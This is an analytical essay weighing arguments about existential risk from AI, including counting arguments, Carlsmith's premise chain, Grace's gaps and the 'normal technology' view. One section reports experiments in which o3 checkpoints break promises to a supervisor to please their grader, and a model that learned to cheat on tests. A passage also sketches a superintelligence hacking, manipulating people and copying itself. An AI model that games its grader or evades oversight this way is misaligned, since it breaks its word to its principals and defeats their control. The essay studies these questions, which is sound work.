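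By 2024 Turner himself was citing these theorems as examples of irrelevant counting. The argument for scheming is based on a count of possible models and the theorems on a count of possible rewards, but both use what is most numerous to predict what training will produce. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had raised a similar doubt about Bostrom's informal argument that because most possible goals would be dangerous, the goals people actually give AI will be too. One error therefore weakens three arguments that have different subjects and look quite different.

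However, instrumental convergence doesn't rest on counting alone. Thorstad separates several claims that people often run together. Power may help with many goals, as money does, and agents may therefore sometimes pursue it. That doesn't mean they would do anything to get it, just as Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank. The case for catastrophe depends on the stronger claim that agents would pursue power so far that they would permanently disempower humanity.

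An AI system would have to be badly misaligned to get that far. One that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned but harmless. Thorstad accepts that training often produces unintended goals. For example, an agent that learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. He thinks language models are less prone to such errors because they understand what people mean. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave good moral reasons.

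That is weak evidence, since a model may answer a moral question correctly and still act differently when doing so brings a greater reward. Researchers could already test for this directly when Thorstad's paper appeared in June 2026.

### Evidence since 2024

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model trying to please its grader and one trying to do what its developers intend will normally behave alike, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore had to create cases where the grader's preferences and the developers' intentions differed.

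The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The documents had to describe both the grader and the leadership because, in early trials, models generalized one party's stated preferences to other people.

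The researchers ran this test on copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of its training. These copies had been through long reinforcement learning to make them more capable, but no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

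Højmark and colleagues found the same trend even in choices as trivial as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later copies sided more often with the grader against users or leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and European law, the balance changed little or not at all. The method had also produced the right result for models they had deliberately trained to please one party. When they tested an open OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on tests, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

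The experiment doesn't make Bostrom's argument sound. Bostrom inferred from the nature of reinforcement learning that systems would seek reward, and that inference still fails. If o3 came to seek reward, people who accepted the argument held a true belief for a bad reason. To rescue the argument, someone would have to repair the faulty step. The experiment is new evidence for the conclusion and has its own likelihood ratio, while the refuted argument's ratio stays at 1. Readers who say that the experiment vindicates Bostrom and then count both are counting the experiment twice. But it would also be wrong to dismiss the experiment because Bostrom had used a bad argument to predict its result.

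The experiment also does not refute Turner's main claim, since o3 had the kind of heavy, outcome-based training that he had excluded from it. His statement that nobody had ever trained a system that intentionally seeks reward is now harder to defend.

The result may not hold for every model. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or o3 may be unusual. Suppose a reader gave a 10% chance to the claim that long reinforcement learning generally makes models seek reward. The reader judges the o3 result to be 4 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and the Olmo result 0.6 times as probable. Multiplying these ratios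 gives 2.4, which raises the reader's confidence in the claim to 21%.

Researchers are also replacing the counting of possibilities with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical description of the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Such models borrow from the study of evolution. In the simplest version, a behaviour that earns more reward than the alternatives has its odds multiplied by a constant factor at each step of training:

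odds after training = odds before × e^(advantage × amount of training)

If a behaviour occurs in one attempt in ten, its odds have to grow ninefold before it occurs in half of them. If it occurs in one attempt in a thousand, its odds have to grow 999-fold, but this takes only about three times as much training if the behaviour has the same advantage in reward. The amount of training depends on how common the behaviour is at the start and how much reward it earns, both of which researchers can measure, and not on how many other behaviours the model might have shown.

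The developers of a model called Beam used an equation of this kind to predict how reinforcement learning would change behaviour. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they fitted its one constant on a single training run, and the predictions for 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in reward. They also found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps to predict its behaviour afterwards, but that a behaviour can become much more or less common during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that a trait can spread even if it doesn't affect the reward, as long as it tends to occur with something that is rewarded.

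These models suggest one reason to expect reward-seeking in particular. Working out what the grader will reward helps on every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind doesn't help on the others. Apollo Research's framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours such general strategies. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. The essay presents this as a hypothesis.

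Other evidence points towards safety. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a model's good traits and then trained the model on harmful examples. Its scores on broad alignment tests fell 0.26 points less than those of a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. But this comparison can't show whether the good traits mattered, because heavy reinforcement learning may fix in place whatever behaviour a model already has, good or bad.

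Much of this work comes from overlapping groups of people. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research co-wrote both the o3 study and the framework. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also co-wrote the framework, and he and Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the o3 study, commented on drafts of Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. That essay argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that requires no roundabout reasoning, and that the same assumptions make a family of related motives plausible. A reader who finds separate essays arguing for several of these motives should count them as one argument.

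An experiment can still surprise the people who run it, which an essay seldom does. Results from other companies also reduce the dependence. For example, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where nothing in the prompt or its written reasoning mentioned grading.

Evidence that a model tries to please its grader falls far short of showing that it would try to take over the world. A model that values reward for its own sake may behave well whenever it believes something is grading it. A schemer would also please the grader, but to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish the two. They also tested only programming tasks. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) still lists as a central open question whether future models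 will have misaligned preferences by default.

### When the arguments change and the conclusion doesn't

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied heavily on the premise of a sudden jump in capability. If one system went from below human level to far above it within days or weeks, its makers would have no time to learn from mistakes and no rival could hold it back. In 2019 Tom Adamczewski described how later writers had moved away from this premise. Christiano, for example, wrote about a gradual loss of control, in which people rely on more and more AI systems that pursue measurable substitutes for what people want. These later writers argued from different premises but still thought that the problem deserved high priority.

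In 2020, Garfinkel scrutinized both the sudden jump and the step from possible goals to actual ones. He thought the classic arguments had received surprisingly little detailed criticism, given how many people had chosen careers because of them. He still thought the risks of AI were worth working on.

One explanation for the change in arguments is that people had already settled on the conclusion and, when a premise began to look weak, replaced it with another, as the clever arguer would. On this view, the newer arguments provide little evidence of danger, because this community would probably have found replacements even if AI were not dangerous. The other explanation is that there were several arguments for the conclusion from the start, and people stopped using the worst one.

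Dates help to show whether an argument was invented to answer an objection, since it can't have been if it came first. AI Impacts cites Christiano discussing the loss of control via inferiority in 2014, the year of Bostrom's book, and Hanson discussing harmful competition in 2001. Neither argument needs a sudden jump, and both are too early to be repairs made after 2019. Readers can't be as sure about arguments that took their present form only in reply to critics.

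If the idea of a sudden jump had supported people's belief that AI is dangerous, they should have become less confident when they gave it up, unless they had gained new evidence in the meantime. Carlsmith's 2021 report, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump, put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, far lower than the figures that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others associated with the classic case usually give. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

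Each explanation is probably true of some of the arguments. The gradual and competitive routes are old enough to count separately from the sudden jump, while the reformulated counting arguments look more like repairs. But the gradual route still depends on AI acting in ways people wouldn't want, so it stays in the first group on the map even without the jump.

### A chain of premises or many routes to ruin

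Carlsmith's estimate comes from a chain of six premises. His report gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build powerful AI systems that plan and act, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
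| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, thought this far too low and objected to the form of the argument. In a 2022 essay he argued that survival needs many things to go right, and that failure in any one of them leads to disaster. In his view, the world has to be in a state where someone could use advanced AI to make it safe, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations in charge have to act well.

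Yudkowsky calls it the *multiple-stage fallacy* when someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. He thinks people who do this don't imagine vividly enough that the earlier stages have already happened, are reluctant to give any stage 95% or more, and forget other ways the event could happen. In a well-known example from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver gave him an even chance at each hurdle and arrived at 2%.

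Carlsmith's chain avoids the first fault in principle because each probability assumes the premises before it. Thorstad restates the same six premises without those assumptions. This doesn't weaken his own argument, but a reader who assigned probabilities to his version and multiplied them would get too low a figure. For example, people usually defend both the third and fourth premises by appealing to instrumental convergence. Suppose that idea has a 50% chance of being right, and that each premise has an 80% chance of being true if it is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Each premise then has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying gives 25%. But the chance that both are true is 34%, because learning that the third is true raises the chance of the fourth from 50% to 68%.

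The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out catastrophes caused by people who use obedient AI to build weapons, so the 5% was not an estimate of all existential risk from AI.

The same objection applies in reverse to Soares's version, because if people are careful enough to meet one condition for survival, they are more likely to meet the others.

Someone can write either kind of list for almost any outcome, so the form can't settle the dispute. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what happens when a condition fails. One false premise in Carlsmith's chain is enough to avoid this kind of catastrophe, whereas one missing condition in Soares's is enough to bring ruin. Which is closer to the truth depends largely on how AI systems turn out when nobody has found a special method of aligning them, which the experiments on training are beginning to measure.

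### One worldview?

In 2025 the journalist Sigal Samuel argued in Vox that the claim that AI will kill everyone is a worldview and not an argument. On this account, people like Yudkowsky and Soares interpret each new fact through their existing assumptions about what intelligence is and how much power it brings. If so, their many arguments all express one outlook. Samuel similarly criticized people who see AI as a normal technology.

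The map supports part of this charge. Three of the ten arguments rely on the premise that superior ability brings control. Few facts about present systems could refute that premise, since no system is yet far superior to people at everything. People will therefore find all three arguments convincing or none of them, depending on whether they already accept the premise.

The charge doesn't fit the arguments about misuse, which appeal to people who disagree about almost everything else, including Turner and Hanson. It also fits the newer research less well than the older essays. People can fit any outcome to a worldview, but the o3 study could have found no trend, and the attempt to repeat it on Olmo found none.

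## Shared sources in the case that the danger is small

The usual argument that AI will take control of the future fails if any one of its steps is false, so sceptics can be right even if most of their objections are wrong. But a long list of objections is worth much less if many of them share a premise, as the ten arguments for danger did.

Some of the positions in *Taxonomy of AI risk counterarguments* offer no reassurance. People who would welcome an AI takeover don't deny that it will happen, and others expect civilisation to collapse before anyone builds superhuman AI. The post cites a British poll in which 61% of those who put the existential risk from AI below 1% gave as a reason that civilisation would be destroyed first.

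Most of the other positions, and most of the gaps that Grace found in the basic case for danger, depend on one of five premises.

| Shared premise | Objections that depend on it |
|---|---|
| AI's abilities will stall or grow slowly | Only brains can think; intelligence has a ceiling near the human level; data will run out; present methods will stop improving |
| AI won't have dangerous aims | Systems may not pursue goals consistently; they may care only about the near future; their values may be close enough to ours; takeover is a poor way to reach most goals |
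| Intelligence doesn't bring control | Human power comes from society and not from individual brains; AI may lack money, rights and allies |
| People will notice and correct problems | Off switches will work; developers will isolate dangerous systems; researchers will solve alignment in time |
| Predictions of doom have a poor record | Past alarms came to nothing; the idea sounds like fiction; the people raising the alarm have something to gain |

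Suppose a reader has twenty objections, four to each of five premises, and gives each objection a 25% chance of being enough to prevent a catastrophe. If all twenty are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. If the four objections to each premise either all succeed or all fail, and the five premises are independent, the chance is 0.75⁵, or 24%.

A reader who then stops believing that progress will be slow loses four objections at once, and the figure rises to 32%. It should probably rise further, because fast progress leaves people less time to notice and correct problems. If that lowers their chance of correcting them from 25% to 15%, the figure becomes 36%.

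### Grace's gaps

In Grace's version of the basic case, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be terrible for people, and systems with such goals will be able to take control. The gaps occur in all three steps.

The claim about goals has a gap because "goal-directed" can mean several things. An agent that always does whatever best serves a fixed set of values has a reason to control anything that could help, which makes it dangerous with most sets of values. But a company that wants a job done can use a system that is goal-directed in a weaker sense. Grace imagines a household robot run by a huge number of reflexes, which reliably tidies up but never looks for strange new ways to do it. Economic pressure to build systems that get things done may therefore not favour the dangerous kind.

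The claim that the goals will be terrible often relies on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that human values are fragile. If someone described them to an AI and left out boredom, for instance, the result might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that people make this kind of mistake when they write something down from memory. A child drawing a face may leave out the nose, but AI systems trained on photographs almost never do. A commenter answers that values are harder to test than faces, and harder to learn because a system can observe only behaviour, which is full of mistakes.

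On control, Grace argues that a system somewhat smarter than a person shouldn't be expected to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

Each of these objections could be right even if the others are wrong. An AI with terrible values might be too weak to impose them, and a very powerful one might have acceptable values. But a gap is only a missing reason, and Grace thinks some of the gaps can probably be filled. If the gaps leave each of the three steps with a 70% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the whole case has a 34% chance. That fits Grace's conclusion that the risk is a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely.

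### When the safeguards fail together

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask sceptics to say how humanity will survive, and describe four main ways it could. Science could stall before AI becomes powerful enough to destroy us, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried.

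Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 66%. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become powerful enough to destroy humanity must still be at least 75% sure that, if it does, at least one of the other three safeguards will work, to keep the total risk to 5%.

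This method can allow for shared flaws, because each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. But the reader has to work out what to infer from those failures. Cappelen and colleagues describe the obstacles to the four safeguards as structurally independent, though they admit that the obstacles to good goals and to oversight overlap. Competition also seems to threaten three of the four. Competing companies and countries are tempted to break a ban. If an AI harmlessly ignored people, developers would go back to work on one they could exploit. And developers who have a system under control are tempted to make it more powerful and less controllable.

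Suppose there is a 20% chance that competition makes all three of these safeguards fail, while each still has an even chance of failing overall. If there is also an even chance that science doesn't stall, the risk is about 12%, nearly twice the original figure.

One safeguard can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. A reader therefore can't assume that better oversight and a better chance of a ban go together.

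### Three popular arguments

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) writes out the premises of three objections common in the media and judges each one.

The *distraction argument* holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future. It also holds that these effects distract people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and California's governor signed several bills on present problems while vetoing one on catastrophic risks. Even if the argument were sound, it would not be evidence about the size of the danger, since a real danger can also be distracting.

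The *argument from human frailty* has three main premises, followed by its conclusion:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as recklessness or poor judgement.
2. If so, reducing those failings can reduce the risk.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human failings would prevent many serious harms, but they find the step to the conclusion unconvincing. People may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. And if every bad decision about technology counts as a human failing, the opening premise is true but uninformative.

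According to the *checkpoints argument*, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people first built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the economy, gave it access to terrible weapons, and failed to switch it off. The other premise is that people could intervene at any of these checkpoints, and the conclusion is that they can prevent the disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker's short version is that nobody should build such a machine.

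Swoboda and colleagues think the best opportunity to intervene is before anyone builds a superintelligence, but they doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could hack into systems, manipulate people and copy itself.

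Only the arguments from frailty and checkpoints bear on how large the danger is, and both rely on people correcting their mistakes, so together they amount to little more than one objection. The reply about the later checkpoints assumes that superior ability brings control, as do three of the ten arguments for danger. Anyone who doubts that premise will doubt the reply along with those three arguments.

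Swoboda and colleagues chose these arguments for their popularity, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the danger. Someone who treats failed objections as evidence of the danger, as Stuart Armstrong did, should give these three failures little weight. The failures don't affect the gaps Grace identified in the argument about what AI systems will want.

### Dismissing the danger without the details

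Many people dismiss existential risk ("x-risk") from AI without examining any of the arguments for it. Krueger's *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* collects rules of thumb that would lead them to do so. By these rules, the claim is doubtful because it sounds like science fiction, it is extreme, nobody can test it, experience with present AI doesn't suggest it, and people who predict technological doom are usually wrong. Krueger thought researchers might be partly right to ignore the subject, because nobody has time to investigate every alarming claim.

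These five reasons for doubt mostly repeat one observation, that the claim predicts something terrible and unprecedented. Any such claim will be extreme, hard to test and unlike ordinary experience, and will probably have already appeared in fiction, so someone who knew what the claim was could have predicted most of the list. Suppose a reader starts at 10% and thinks that the strangeness of the claim should halve the odds. That gives about 5%, but halving the odds again for each of the other four reasons would give about 0.3%.

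Two rules in the taxonomy do rest on other facts. One is that market prices give no sign that superhuman AI is near, which readers can check again as prices change. The other is that companies, researchers and activists may gain from the alarm. That is a good reason to discount their opinions, but a weaker one for discounting an experiment that others can repeat.

Scholars use the science-fiction rule too. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), trace today's debates to the 1990s and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote of a coming "Singularity" in which AI would rapidly outgrow people. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the debate. The arguments for danger would share a source if they all came from Vinge, but the statistician I. J. Good had already described an explosion of machine intelligence in 1965, and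 experiments on whether training makes models seek reward don't depend on either writer.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, often based on treating AI as if it were human. For example, some of the papers assume that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious. That is a serious flaw in those papers, but none of the ten arguments on the AI Impacts list requires AI to be conscious. The review also covers only work listed in academic databases by September 2024, and the debate takes place largely on blogs and in books.

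The best defence of these rules is that they work well elsewhere. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* describes Alice, who has good technical theories of why AI is dangerous, and Bob, who points to humanity's long record of progress. That progress has continued through many kinds of disaster, while even very good theories have often turned out to be wrong. On this view, a good theory makes a danger worth considering but still has a decent chance of being mistaken.

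Bob's record, however, couldn't include a human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Even a rule that is right about 99 alarms in 100 leaves a 1% chance of disaster, which is a lot when the disaster is extinction. One reader of the post accepted the rules for a first look at a subject, but thought that people who have studied the arguments should either find a real flaw or become more willing to believe them.

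### What fast progress leaves standing

The expectation that the world will change slowly has a poor record in AI. Benjamin Todd scored recent forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. People had given many reasons to expect a slowdown, including a shortage of data and the limits of existing methods. Because these reasons all led to the same prediction, which has been wrong so far, they are all much weaker now.

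Obstacles such as a shortage of data could still stall progress, but Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and point out that such obstacles matter more for the coming decades. A delay helps only if people use the time to make AI safer.

Objections about what AI systems want have held up much better. Grace sketched how the world might look if each gap mattered. In one sketch, most demand is for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That no longer fits well, because developers now put great effort into agents that carry out long tasks. Ability alone doesn't refute another sketch, in which many AI systems plan and compete, perhaps to make a company profitable, but none shows any wish to take over the universe.

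Grace also says that we have to measure how strongly training pushes systems towards pursuing goals, and how strong a push would be dangerous. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 model begins to measure the push, but it can't show how much further a model would have to go before it tried to seize power. Alex Turner's criticism of counting arguments also belongs in this group, because faster progress doesn't refute it.

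The objection that intelligence doesn't bring control also survives, though in a weaker form. Versions of this one objection appear in the taxonomy, in Grace's list and in the title of an interview with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). Cappelen and colleagues reply that no single system needs to be a genius, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could run much of the economy and many weapons. Grace accepts that numbers matter and thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over.

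### AI as normal technology

The most influential recent alternative to the case for danger is Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but turning these into products takes longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects to take decades.

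They also think that people and organisations can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs, and that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They would prepare for catastrophes by making society more resilient, and they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities grow quickly. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should therefore change how convincing their view is. So the evidence that weakened the slow-progress group doesn't count against this view, and testing it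 requires looking at how people use AI.

Evidence of slow adoption mainly supports the economic half of the view. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because a tool that few offices use could still help someone make a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their economic and safety arguments are largely different once a reader accepts a few basic premises, notably that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, as one would expect if a shared flaw is the main risk. Even if they are right about superintelligence, they still need to address the millions of ordinary AI systems that Cappelen and colleagues describe in order to defend the safety half.

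Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from tools and training, which keep improving. The best programs have tied with professional forecasters on Metaculus, so the prediction about forecasting has held there, but narrowly. AI has beaten elite debaters at changing political opinions, but that is not the same as persuading people to act against their own interests.

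Their position on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has shifted. In the guide they said it would not lead to superintelligence, because obstacles outside the technology would remain, though they admitted in a footnote that they would be more likely to be wrong if it were achieved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern of the past.

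Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards self-improvement. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This part of their case concerns what AI can't yet do, so better agents could refute it without refuting their claim that institutions change slowly.

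Critics mostly attack the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from AI's gradual spread to the conclusion that it is like past technologies, and so normal. Its author thinks some of their policies may be right precisely because AI isn't normal. The journalist Derek Thompson explains that self-improvement would break the comparison because cars, though they changed the world, never turned themselves into fighter jets.

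In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people can, including managing other AI systems. Theahura sees no reason why it couldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing a job and train AI on the recordings. AI with these abilities would remove obstacles caused by a shortage of skilled people, but an AI that can do a doctor's job still needs legal permission to practise.

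If AI agents began to do open-ended research well, several sceptical objections would weaken together. The gap that Kapoor and colleagues point to would close, the comparison with electricity would become less convincing, and people would have less time to correct mistakes. The result would be much weaker evidence about whether AI systems have dangerous goals.
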